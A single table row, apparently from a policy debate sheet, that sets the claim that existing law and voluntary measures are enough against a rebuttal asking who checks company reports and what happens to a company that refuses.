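| Existing law and voluntary measures are enough | Who checks what companies report, and what happens to a company that refuses? |
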